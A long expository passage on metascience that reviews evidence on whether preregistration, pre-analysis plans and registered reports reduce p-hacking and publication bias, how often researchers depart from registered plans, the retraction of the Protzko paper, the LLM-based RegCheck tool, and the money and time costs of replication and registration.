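Economists look for bias in the distribution of z-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. A result is significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic exceeds 1.96. This threshold is only a convention, so without bias, results should be about as common just above it as just below it. A surplus just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance or that journals rejected results that fell short. The share of hypotheses that are true affects this test less than it affects a count of positive results, especially when researchers look only at results close to the threshold.

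Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration by itself reduced p-hacking or publication bias, but trials registered with a pre-analysis plan showed less of both.

The working paper, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), shows how large these differences were. Near the threshold, results from registered trials were only about two percentage points less likely to be on the significant side than results from unregistered trials, which is well within chance. Among registered trials, those with a complete plan had a share of significant results about ten points lower than those without one. The team also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant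 one:

| Trials | How many times likelier a significant result was to appear |
|---|---|
| Unregistered | 1.67 |
| Registered, all | 1.65 |
| Registered, no complete plan | 2.09 |
| Registered, complete plan | 1.38 |

Registered trials without a plan look worse than unregistered trials. Registration alone is unlikely to cause publication bias, so either the groups differ in some other way or the estimates are noisy. The benefit of having a plan looks less than half as large when trials with a plan are compared with unregistered trials (1.38 against 1.67) rather than with registered trials that lack one.

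Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as registered if the entry was made any time before the trial ended, by which point the researchers could have seen some data. Only 29 articles reported trials that were registered before they began, and even these had a surplus of results just above the significance threshold. Economists' randomised trials already show less p-hacking than their other studies, so registration had less to correct. The analysis adjusted for the journal and for the authors' sex, institutions and editorial posts, so prestige is unlikely to explain the benefit of a pre-analysis plan. It could not adjust for how conscientious the authors were.

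Still, the result is what the forking-paths argument predicts, since a vague registry entry rules out hardly any specifications.

### Clinical trials before and after registration

In medicine, trial registration went from rare to compulsory within a few years, so results from before and after the change can be compared. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, and two (8%) found such a benefit.

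Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If their investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. This is the best evidence in the study that registration itself mattered, because it shows how the earlier trials could have produced so many positive results, although it does not prove that they did so in this way.

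Kaplan and Irvin could exclude several other explanations. Trials compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments were not tested against stronger alternatives. Publication bias is also unlikely to matter much, because nearly all large NHLBI trials get published.

In their list of trials, the drop remains among those that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events as the primary outcome, with 7 of 14 showing a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. A change in primary outcomes could otherwise have explained the drop, because more than half of the earlier trials used one such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can often shift, while nearly all the later trials counted events.

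The later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes between the two periods. Routine care for heart patients improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI also became much more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they cannot establish cause. Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period have given mixed results, though most found smaller effects in the registered ones.

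Registered reports in medicine can't yet show whether the format leads to different results. Anthony, Tisseaux and Naudet found that clinical trials rarely use it, and that the few they identified all came from one group of journals and did not always follow the format's basic rules.

### Whether riskier hypotheses or more careful authors explain the gap

Replications explain little of the large gap between registered reports and ordinary articles. Many registered reports are replications, and about half of replications fail, which could lower the average. But O'Mahony notes that the rate in the 2021 comparison ranged from 43% to 50%, depending on whether it included replications, which leaves a gap of more than 40 points.

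Researchers might also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, since a journal that has already accepted the paper cannot reject it for a null result. Registered reports would then contain more null results even if ordinary articles were unbiased. This probably happens to some extent, but the hypotheses in ordinary articles are evidently not likely enough to be true to explain a 96% rate of positive results. If they were, nearly all of those results should hold up in new data. In SCORE, only 49% of psychology papers replicated, and in the 2015 psychology project only 36% of results did.

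This argument is weaker against the matched comparison. An unbiased literature with 90% power would reach O'Mahony's 78% if about 86% of its hypotheses were true. That share is optimistic, given how often findings fail to replicate, but riskier hypotheses could plausibly explain a fair part of the 32-point gap.

Parapsychology provides an unusual test because, if psychic abilities do not exist, all of its hypotheses are false and none is riskier than another. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared studies from a specialist registry at the University of Edinburgh with unregistered studies in the journals that had published the registered ones. The registered studies supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, and the unregistered ones supported 95 of 204 (47%). Early registered reports in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* supported 8% of their hypotheses, compared with 28%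 for the journal's ordinary articles.

If people cannot see the future, something other than the truth of the hypotheses must have produced these gaps. Publication bias could explain much of them, because the registered group included results that had appeared only in the registry. The 16% is also about three times what chance should produce, so registration did not remove every source of error. Some experiments may have let participants pick up the answers by ordinary means. Eight registered studies had yet to report any results. Watt co-founded the registry, and the two researchers coded the papers themselves.

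Not every comparison finds the expected drop in effect size among preregistered studies. *Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli*, a meta-analysis of studies on whether the body reacts to events before they happen, reports an average effect of 0.31 in 14 preregistered studies and 0.24 in 22 others. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is not evidence that preregistration enlarges effects.

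Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries reduce bias only when someone reviews the plans. The Edinburgh registry reviews every confirmatory plan, asks for changes to almost all of them, and does not let researchers hide an entry later. Most psychology registries accept whatever researchers upload. Wiseman and Watt's suggestion fits the economists' finding about detailed plans and the weak results for unreviewed preregistration. It is sensible but remains a hypothesis, because the studies differ in so many other ways.

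It is harder to rule out that registered reports attract more careful researchers, who might have reported fewer false positives in any format. Two facts count against this as the full explanation. The researchers who preregistered in van den Akker's sample also seem to have been more careful than average, judging by their samples and power calculations, yet they reported as many positive results as the others. In the study of quality ratings, about half of the comparison papers had the same lead author as the registered report. But the same researcher may well choose the registered report for a project that is already better planned, and matching published papers cannot exclude that.

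### Trials that assign the format at random

Random assignment would remove this problem, and the Center for Open Science is running two randomized trials. Its *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes one based on the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Researchers who want early access to the data must normally submit either a preregistration or a registered report. The Center randomly assigns those who join the trial to one of the two, and they answer surveys about their progress every three months.

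Every group in the trial commits to a plan in advance, so the trial can show what peer review and in-principle acceptance add to a preregistration, but not whether preregistration is better than an ordinary study. Participants may also abandon the registered report if it proves too difficult. If the less organised participants do so, the only fair comparison will be between the groups as originally assigned. The Center has not yet reported results.

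The Center's *Registered Revisions Project* randomises papers instead of researchers. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, authors in one group submit a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the paper in principle if it approves the plan. The other authors revise as usual. The project tracks how often authors report null results, among other outcomes. It can affect only work done during revision, when authors already know their main results. In a pilot at seven journals, 24 manuscripts had entered the trial by the end of May 2025 and five had received a final decision.

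Neither trial will show directly whether registered findings are more often true. That would require replicating a sample of positive findings from registered reports and a matched sample from ordinary articles. The large replication projects mostly drew on papers from before the format was common. Even SCORE's newest papers date from 2018, when the team behind the 96% figure had only 71 registered reports in psychology to study. A scoping review presented in June 2026, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, still described the evidence on the format in psychology as limited. It also cautioned that any benefit may depend on the quality of the whole process of producing and reviewing the reports.

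## Whether researchers keep to their registered plans

In the matched comparison, psychology studies with ordinary preregistration supported as many of their hypotheses as studies without it. Pick, Takola and colleagues suggest in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that one reason may be that many researchers depart from their plans or write plans too loose to constrain them. Anyone with access to the plan and the paper can compare them, but the work is slow and few people do it.

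### Comparing a plan with a paper

An auditor splits the study into elements, such as the outcome measure and the rule for excluding participants. For each element, she asks whether someone outside the study could carry out the plan as written. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues call this producibility in *Preregistration in Psychology*. If the plan is producible, she compares it with what the paper reports. If the two differ, she checks whether the paper discloses the change.

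Suppose the walking team registered a study of 170 children and published a positive result. The audit might look like this:

| Element | Registered plan | Paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A ten-minute walk raises arithmetic scores | The same | Consistent |
| Data collection | Test the children "after the walk" | Tested 20 minutes after the walk | Plan too vague to judge |
| Outcome | Right answers out of twenty | Right answers per minute | Undisclosed departure |
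| Exclusions | Children more than five minutes late | The same, plus six children who felt ill, with an explanation | Disclosed departure |
| Statistical test | Compare the two averages, p < 0.05 | The same | Consistent |

The new outcome is the most worrying entry, because the team may have switched to speed after accuracy showed nothing. Choosing between outcomes in this way nearly doubled the false positive rate on its own in simulations by Simmons and colleagues. The vague entry is easier to overlook. Nobody can break a plan that says only "after the walk", so an audit that counts only departures will favour the vaguest plans.

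Auditors also disagree with each other. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) point out in *RegCheck* that researchers have no agreed standard for what a registration should specify or what counts as a departure. The choice of standard can change an audit's result. Bakker and colleagues (2020) judged 105 preregistrations from 2016 against a list of 34 choices that researchers can exploit, and found that plans written on a form with specific questions were more complete than free-form ones. A later reanalysis of the same data, using only six basic elements, found no difference between the two formats.

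### How complete the plans are

Of 146 preregistrations behind psychology articles published in 2020 by researchers in German-speaking countries, 78 (53%) contained all six elements that coders looked for: the predicted result, the measures, the sample size, the exclusion rules, the planned analysis and a time stamp. The average was 5.4, so an incomplete plan usually lacked only one element. But the coders mostly recorded only whether a plan mentioned an element, so "We will exclude outliers" could count as an exclusion rule even though it lets the team decide afterwards who was an outlier.

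Completeness was only weakly correlated with a journal's impact factor (0.15, which could be due to chance), and journals with stronger transparency policies did no better. Thirteen articles gave a wrong link to their plan, and the coders could not find the right document within five minutes.

Economists and political scientists have a similar record. Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, checked whether 195 plans specified a clear hypothesis, the primary outcome, the explanatory variable and the statistical model. Only slightly more than half specified all four. Researchers wrote those plans between 2011 and 2016, when the practice was new in both fields, so recent ones may be better. In psychology, however, plans did not noticeably improve over the period that van den Akker's team studied.

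### Three hundred comparisons in psychology

*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) is the main audit of whether psychologists follow their plans. It compared 300 preregistrations with the corresponding papers, which appeared in 40 journals between 2017 and 2020. All the papers came from researchers who had earned badges or prizes for preregistering, so they may have been more careful than most.

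Many registered plans lacked methodological detail, and researchers often departed from them but rarely discussed the changes. Van den Akker and colleagues found inconsistencies between plans and papers in how researchers measured and manipulated variables, defined the outcome, collected data, specified the statistical model and set the inference criteria (the rules for deciding whether a result supports the hypothesis).

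Researchers were best at defining their variables in advance and keeping to the definitions. Most inconsistencies were in data collection, statistical models and exclusions. This is a problem because researchers can p-hack without changing the outcome measure. If the walking team fixed its outcome but not its exclusions, adjustments or subgroups, it would still have 12 of its original 24 specifications to choose from.

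Replications were no more faithful to their plans than original studies. This is surprising, since a replicator has a published procedure to copy.

Hypotheses also change between plan and paper. In *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023), van den Akker and colleagues compared the hypotheses in 459 preregistrations with those in the published articles. More than half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, more than half added an unregistered one, and about a fifth changed the direction of a prediction. The added hypotheses were not clearly more likely to be statistically significant, which is some evidence against the suspicion that researchers were replacing registered hypotheses with ones that had produced significant results.

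Cummins and colleagues cite audits that found frequent departures from registered plans outside psychology too, in gambling research, autism research and medicine. As evidence that authors often fail to report these departures, they cite a review by the TARG Meta-Research Group (2023), *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*. Some authors probably just forget what they registered, since a team may write its paper years after its plan, and those who never reread the plan may not realize they departed from it.

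### Switched outcomes in medical trials

A clinical trial may measure dozens of outcomes, so researchers have many chances to swap the ones they registered for others. For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They compared each report with the trial's protocol or registry entry and wrote to the journal whenever the outcomes did not match.

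Of 67 trials, 58 needed a correction letter. On average, the trials correctly reported about three-quarters of their registered primary outcomes and just over half of their secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without declaring them as new.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The share published varied by journal, from none to all. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to explain changed outcomes. But the correspondence showed that many editors misunderstood these requirements, so a journal's endorsement of a guideline is weak evidence that its editors enforce it.

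Peer reviewers seldom check registrations. In a 2013 survey that Cummins and colleagues cite, only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. More recent data from the publisher PLOS suggest that very few editors or reviewers there look at registrations. In *Discrepancy review*, Thibault and Clark (2022) tried assigning the check to a separate reviewer who did nothing else, in a feasibility study that included 18 manuscripts submitted to *Nicotine and Tobacco Research*. Checking submitted manuscripts has an advantage over COMPare's letters because the authors can still correct the paper.

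### When a departure improves a test

Some departures are sensible. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that a departure can make a test more or less severe, in Mayo's sense of how likely the test was to expose a false claim, and that a departure can also make the conclusion more valid. Good reasons to depart include unforeseen events, mistakes in the plan, and statistical assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

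Suppose the walking team registered a standard test that assumes both groups' scores are equally spread out. Bad weather then leaves the team with 40 walkers and 120 readers, and the walkers' scores are twice as spread out as the readers'. If walking has no effect, the planned test will give a false positive about 15% of the time. Keeping to the plan would be a mistake here, because a version of the test that allows for unequal spread brings the rate back to about 5%. The team can also see that the spreads differ without knowing which group did better, so the switch gives it little opportunity to favour one result.

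Dropping the six ill children is harder to judge because the published sentence would be the same whether the decision was reasonable or harmful. It was reasonable if the team decided before looking at any scores, but harmful if the team first noticed that six low scores among the walkers were weakening the result and only then recalled that those children had seemed ill.

Disclosing a change helps because the team can then report both the planned and revised analyses. If the two results agree, the reason for the change hardly matters. If only one is significant, and the team would have claimed success from either, the false positive rate is at most 10%, and probably closer to 5% because the analyses overlap. That limit assumes the team would not have tried a third analysis if the first two had failed. Readers have to trust that this is true, but they are still better off than readers of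 a paper with an undisclosed change, who think the rate is 5% and have no reason to question it.

The researchers who checked 146 psychology preregistrations departed from their own registered plan. They had registered a 21-item completeness score and dropped three items because the coders disagreed too often, as the plan allowed. They then dropped six more, which the plan did not allow, because those items made sense only for certain designs. A survey, for instance, has no experimental manipulation to check. They also developed the six-element standard during this revision, so the 53% figure is exploratory. But they explained the change and also reported results for the original score, and the new standard is fairer to studies that are not experiments.

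Pick and colleagues likewise expect authors to document and justify departures from their plans, and Willroth and Atherton (2024) suggest listing them in a table. This would be an easy improvement, since an editor can read a table of five changes in a minute but would otherwise have to compare two long documents line by line to find them.

### The retraction of a paper about rigour

A prominent paper in favour of preregistration turned out to have misdescribed its own preregistration. Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had found 16 new effects using large samples, preregistration and open methods, then repeated one another's work. Of the replication attempts, 86% gave significant results. When one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect averaged 97% of its original size, compared with about half in earlier projects.

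The Center for Open Science called the paper a proof of concept for these practices in a blog post, *the reforms are working*. The Center's executive director, Brian Nosek, was one of the paper's authors.

The paper stated that all confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered, including those for the project as a whole. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) reported finding no preregistered plan for its main claim. The project originally set out to study a "decline effect", the idea that effects shrink merely because scientists keep investigating them. Its registered documents did not say how the team would measure replicability or relate it to rigorous methods.

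The computer scientist Jessica Hullman went through the project's public files in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023). A 2018 plan described an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and a 2019 plan described exploratory analyses that did not appear in the paper. The team added the notebooks containing the main results about a year after the 2019 plan.

The missing plan mattered because the team had several ways to define success. It counted a replication as successful if the result was significant in the predicted direction, and it included laboratories' repeats of their own findings. The paper's supplementary material reported another measure, whether the new result fell inside the first test's confidence interval. The student magazine Spiegeloog noted that only 71% of independent replications succeeded by that measure. Either measure is defensible, but without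 a registered choice, readers could not tell whether the team had picked its measure after seeing the results.

Even with a registered plan, the project could not have shown that these practices caused the high replication rate, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working without them. Readers also needed to know how the laboratories had found their 16 effects. According to the paper, every pilot study had to be preregistered, but Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, found registrations for only a handful, and an early draft had left the decision to each laboratory.

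The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months in which Hullman served as a reviewer. The journal said in its notice that the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test and had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title. It also said that they had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data and had reported the data and analyses incompletely.

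*Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes a statement in which the retracted paper's authors said, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They accepted that they had wrongly described analyses as preregistered, but disputed the journal's other concerns. Hullman thinks their account understates the problem, because peer reviewers had asked about the pilot studies well before publication. In a comment on Hullman's post, Gelman did not oppose the retraction but said that journals would retract a huge number of papers every month if they applied the same standard to everyone.

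Gelman is probably right about that, and the case is not evidence that preregistration fails to make findings more replicable. It does show that a statement that "all analyses were preregistered" carries little weight until someone checks the files. Reviewers at a leading journal let the statement through, although several authors were experts on this subject. Outsiders used the public record to find the error within weeks of publication, but correcting the literature took most of a year.

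### Comparing plans and papers automatically

Malte Elson, one of the peer reviewers who had asked about the pilot studies, later helped build RegCheck, a tool that uses a language model to compare a registration with a paper. Cummins and colleagues released it as free, open-source software. The user uploads both documents, chooses which elements to compare, and defines each one. The software splits the documents into short overlapping passages and finds those closest in meaning to each definition. The model then summarises the passages and labels each element as a departure, no departure, or too little information to tell.

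The report shows the relevant quotations from the two documents side by side, so the user can check the verdict. Each report takes one to ten minutes to produce and costs about 40 cents with ChatGPT-5, the default model in January 2026.

At that time Cummins and colleagues had no accuracy figures to report for RegCheck. In informal testing they found it generally very accurate, and it often caught departures from the plan that members of their own team had missed, such as small changes to a numerical inclusion threshold. They had begun formal tests in psychology, medicine and economics. Because human auditors disagree, the tests measure whether RegCheck agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. The team also plans to generate artificial plans and papers with planted inconsistencies, so the right answers would be known, although artificial papers may be easier to check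 than real ones.

Even an accurate tool would raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of departures and wrongly flags 10% of the elements that match. If two of a paper's ten elements changed, the tool will on average raise 1.8 correct flags and 0.8 false ones, so about three flags in ten will be wrong. If the errors were independent, a paper that followed its plan would still have a 65% chance of at least one flag. An editor should therefore read the quotations before accusing anyone, but this is far less work than reading both documents in full.

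The tool can compare only what the authors wrote down. It cannot detect whether they had seen the data before registering or had run other, unreported analyses. Peer reviewers also need permission before uploading a confidential manuscript.

RegCheck may have its largest effect in medicine, where researchers writing Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on treatments, already have to check trials for important differences between registration and publication. According to the University of Bern's *Transparency in clinical trials*, RegCheck will become part of INSPECT-SR, a tool for assessing the trials that go into such reviews. Cummins and colleagues are also working on a version that compares the registered plan with the analysis code, which could reveal departures not reported in the paper.

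## What replication and advance commitment cost in money and time

RegCheck can compare a paper with its registered plan for about 40 cents. Testing the paper's claim with new data often costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes years. Committing to a plan in advance costs much less than that, but researchers have to spend their own time on it before they know whether the study will find anything.

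### What the cancer biology project spent

The most detailed accounts come from a project that set out to repeat 193 cancer biology experiments. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team dropped 83 experiments after corresponding with the original authors. The team then submitted plans for 97 of the remaining 110 to the journal *eLife* as registered reports, and the journal accepted plans covering 87. Laboratories started 76 of these and finished 50.

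Many of the problems came from missing information. To choose a sample size, the team needed to know how large and how variable the original results were. These data were public for only four experiments, and for 131 (68%) the original authors shared nothing when asked. The team sometimes had to estimate them by measuring the bars in a published graph. The papers also left out basic details of the methods, such as how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse. The original authors were extremely helpful for 26% of experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or did not reply.

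Materials were another obstacle. For 136 experiments the team had to ask for a cell line, an antibody or other material it could not buy, and authors offered to share for 94 of them. In one case the team waited more than a year for a signed agreement to transfer a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), then gave up and made its own. Approved protocols also often failed in the laboratory, and only 25 of the 87 accepted experiments needed no changes.

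All this raised the project's cost. An appendix to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* shows that the team budgeted $25,000 per paper but spent an average of $52,574. By the time the estimate neared $40,000 per paper, the project had cut its target from 50 papers to 37, Grens reported in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks*. The experiments cost $1,524,640 in total.

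The main text of the article gives about $53,000 as the cost per experiment, but that figure matches the total divided by 29 papers. Divided by the 50 completed experiments, the total comes to about $30,500 each. The true cost was higher, because the total leaves out staff, administration and donated supplies. Some of the money also went to unfinished work. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, work on four papers stopped without any experimental outcome, and work on two more produced only incomplete outcomes.

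An average replication took 197 weeks, or nearly four years:

| Phase | Average length in weeks |
|---|---|
| Designing the replication and writing the plan | 30 |
| Peer review of the plan | 19 |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 |
| Running the experiments | 90 |
| Analysing the data and writing the paper | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |

Better record-keeping by the original authors would have shortened several of these phases. The papers dated from 2010 to 2012, and many journals have since tightened their rules, but gaps remain even where authors share data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58% of them from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. The teams had most trouble working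 out how the authors had cleaned the data and which participants they had excluded.

### What SCORE spent per claim

DARPA committed $6,758,088 to the Center for Open Science for its part in SCORE between February 2019 and March 2023, according to HigherGov, a database of American government awards. The original sum was less than half as large. SCORE tested 274 claims from 164 papers with new evidence, which gives these rough costs:

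| Project | Recorded spending | Per experiment or claim tested | Per paper tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer biology | $1.52 million | $30,500 | $66,300 |
| SCORE | $6.76 million | $24,700 | $41,200 |

The two rows are not strictly comparable. The Center for Open Science's *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019) explains that SCORE's money also paid for a large database of claims and for reruns of original analyses. The replications alone therefore cost less than the table suggests, but the SCORE figure leaves out any unfunded time the programme's 865 collaborators gave.

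Testing one claim from each of the 27,407 papers in SCORE's original pool would cost about $680 million, at $24,700 per claim. That pool covers ten years of work in only 62 journals. Nobody is likely to pay for this, so most claims will go untested unless testing becomes much cheaper.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication were not enough for any method to determine reliably whether the finding had replicated. A funder who wants to settle a question may therefore have to pay for several replications or one very large one.

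The papers SCORE tested were published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science started the project in 2019 and reported the main results in 2026, so readers waited between 8 and 17 years. For the oldest papers, most of the wait was for someone to organise a test. Collecting new data accounts for only part of the delay. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) notes that SCORE's robustness tests, which used the original data, covered papers from the same years and also came out in 2026.

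### Citations before and after a failed replication

Researchers keep citing a finding while it is still untested. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined findings from three large replication projects, which covered leading journals in psychology and economics as well as *Nature* and *Science*. According to a summary in *Pandora's Box*, researchers had cited the findings that failed to replicate more often than those that replicated. The gap existed before and after the replications were published, and only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure.

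One possible reason is that surprising findings attract attention and are also less likely to be true. If Serra-Garcia and Gneezy are right, checking popular findings first would expose more errors than it did in Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation, which assumed no link between citations and truth.

A failed replication seems to reduce citations somewhat. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they covered few failures. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared each paper's citations before and after the failure for 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell by 14% on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the drop grew with time.

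This evidence is fairly weak. Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that had replicated or had never been tested, so they could not separate the effect of a failed replication from a general loss of interest in the papers' topics. The immediate drop disappeared in one of their statistical models, although the growing decline remained in all of them. They also did not preregister the study. However, they counted critical citations along with favourable ones, so the fall in favourable citations is probably larger than 14%.

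Even if the estimate is right, a failed replication prevents few citations compared with the number a paper has already gathered. In a typical case from their data, a paper came out in 2007 and the failed replication in 2017. A paper cited 20 times a year will have about 200 citations by then, and the failure prevents only about three a year afterwards. *A Mapping Review of Registered Replication Reports In Psychological Science* (Schwartz, Lamm and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 projects in which many laboratories repeated one finding under a plan accepted in advance. It found long timelines, low replication success and stable citation patterns.

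### What preregistration costs researchers

Nobody seems to have measured how many hours a preregistration takes, but researchers have described how it affects their work. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, surveyed 299 researchers, mostly psychologists, who had published both preregistered and ordinary studies, and 56 who had never preregistered. The first group rated the effect they had experienced and the second group the effect they expected. On the seven-point scale, 4 means no effect and lower numbers mean harm:

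| Aspect of the work | With experience | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Hypothesis | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Study design | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Collaboration in the team | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Work-related stress | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Total length of the project | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Both groups thought preregistration makes projects longer and more stressful. The experienced researchers mostly considered this worthwhile, and 88% would recommend preregistration to others in their field. Among those without experience, 45% would recommend it and only 7% would consider it for their own work.

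The survey probably makes preregistration look better than it is. Everyone in the experienced group had published a preregistered study, so that group excluded people who had tried the practice and given up. Researchers whose preregistered studies were still unpublished gave ratings between those of the experienced and inexperienced groups. The views of the inexperienced group are even less certain, because fewer than 3% of the people invited ended up in the sample. Known supporters of preregistration signed the invitation, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

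*Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research* reports a similar divide among the animal researchers interviewed. Some who had preregistered said it improved their planning and sped up publication. Those who had not worried that competitors would steal their ideas, while experienced users thought a dated record protected them against this.

The work also grows with the number of decisions a plan covers. Suppose the walking team can foresee eight possible problems with its data, such as skewed scores or a large number of latecomers. If the right response to each problem depends on which others occur, a complete plan has to cover 2⁸, or 256, combinations, nearly all of which will never occur. Economists' field trials often measure dozens of outcomes over several years, which makes a complete plan even harder to write. This is a good reason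 to limit a pre-analysis plan to a few primary tests and leave the rest openly exploratory.

In the economics trials that Brodeur, Cook and colleagues studied, only registration with a detailed analysis plan was associated with less p-hacking. A plan that specifies one test exactly is therefore probably worth more than one that mentions twenty outcomes loosely, and it may well take less time to write. However, Bakker and colleagues, who compared structured and free-form plans in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, could not determine whether the benefits of a detailed plan outweigh the work of preparing it.

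Sarafoglou and colleagues suggest analysis blinding as a more flexible alternative. A colleague of the walking team would shuffle the test scores among the children before handing over the data. The team could then see whether the scores were skewed and how many children had arrived late, but not whether the walkers had done better. It would choose its analysis using the shuffled data, then run that analysis once on the real scores. The team would not have to plan for surprises that never happen. But blinding would not improve a poor design, because the team would already have collected the data.

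### How long Stage 1 review takes

Researchers who submit registered reports also have to wait for reviewers before they can start. In the cancer biology project, Stage 1 review took an average of 19 weeks, and half of the plans took between 15 and 24 weeks. Review took less than a tenth of the total time, and the experiments took 90 weeks. The same wait would matter much more to a psychologist who could collect all the data online in a week. These plans were also unusual because they described replications and the journal always invited an original author to take part in the review.

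Authors' ratings suggest that review speed is a weak point, though not a severe one. *Registered Reports Community Feedback* (Meghreblian, 2023) introduced a website that collects anonymous ratings of how journals handle the format. On the Cardiff University page for *Nature Human Behaviour*, nine authors rated the speed of Stage 1 peer review 3.4 out of 5 on average, the lowest score on any Stage 1 question they answered. The quality of those reviews scored 4. Ratings from nine volunteers about one journal are weak evidence, and they do not measure how long anyone waited.

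Concerns about time also keep people from trying registered reports. Meghreblian regularly suggests the format to friends who are starting a study, and they often reply that they are too busy for the upfront work. Authors may get some of this time back later, because with in-principle acceptance they don't have to take a null result from journal to journal. Sarafoglou and colleagues mention other researchers who think registered reports save time overall. In the cancer biology project, though, review of the finished papers took 22 weeks, slightly longer than review of the plans.

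### Whether the savings cover the costs

Stage 1 review saves money when it catches a flaw before anyone has paid for the experiment. Reviewers asked for changes to all 32 registered reports that the cancer biology team submitted. In a study of how cancer cells respond to a drug, for example, one change added a check that all the cells were growing when they received the drug. Reviewers of the same study accepted cell lines that differed from the original ones, but after the replication failed, they gave this difference as a likely reason. A review of the finished paper alone would not have shown that experts had considered the cells suitable before the results were known.

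As a rough calculation, if Stage 1 review stops one hopeless experiment in ten, and an experiment takes 90 weeks, review saves an average of nine weeks of laboratory work per study. It also adds a 19-week wait, but the researchers can do something else during that time, so review is worthwhile for slow and expensive work. For a one-week online survey, the same review would save half a day of data collection, so the reason to use it would have to be that it produces better evidence.

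The potential savings across a whole field are large. Pick and colleagues cite estimates that 45% of ecological research is never published and that poor design wastes 67% of what is, which together imply that about 82% of the research is wasted. If registration rescued one study in twenty, it would pay for itself as long as it added less than 5% to the cost of each study. "Wasted" is probably too strong a word, since a badly designed study can still teach its authors something. But the estimates would have to be far too high for a few days of planning not to be worthwhile.

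It is less clear how much waste registration prevents. Pick and colleagues also cite Purgar and colleagues (2024) for the view that wider registration would make research more cost-effective, though that evidence comes mainly from medicine. Registration without in-principle acceptance can prevent only part of this waste, because null results may still go unpublished. This matters especially in animal research. Errington and colleagues cite an estimate that only 26% of the animals used contribute to published data.

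Replication saves money in a different way, by steering later research away from false findings. Errington and colleagues think replication may cost little compared with building on a finding that does not hold up. Whether it does depends on how much researchers respond to failed replications. If a replication costs $30,000 and half of the tested findings fail, each failure has to save $60,000 for the replications to break even. If a failure prevents only 14% of later work on a finding, in line with the fall in citations, the finding must otherwise have attracted about $430,000 of further research. A popular line of cancer research could easily exceed that sum, but most published findings probably would not. This threshold is rough because citations are a poor measure of spending, and it would be considerably lower if researchers took more notice of failed replications.

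### How many researchers register their studies

Preregistration has become fairly common in some fields and remains rare in others. Pick and colleagues report that surveys found it in 0% to 3% of social science articles from 2014 to 2017. Later surveys found rates of 16% in political science in 2021 and 7% to 16% in psychology in 2022. Across organisational behaviour journals, the rate ranged from 0% to 25% in 2020. An informal survey of ecology and evolutionary biology found that fewer than 1% of studies from 2023 included a preregistration.

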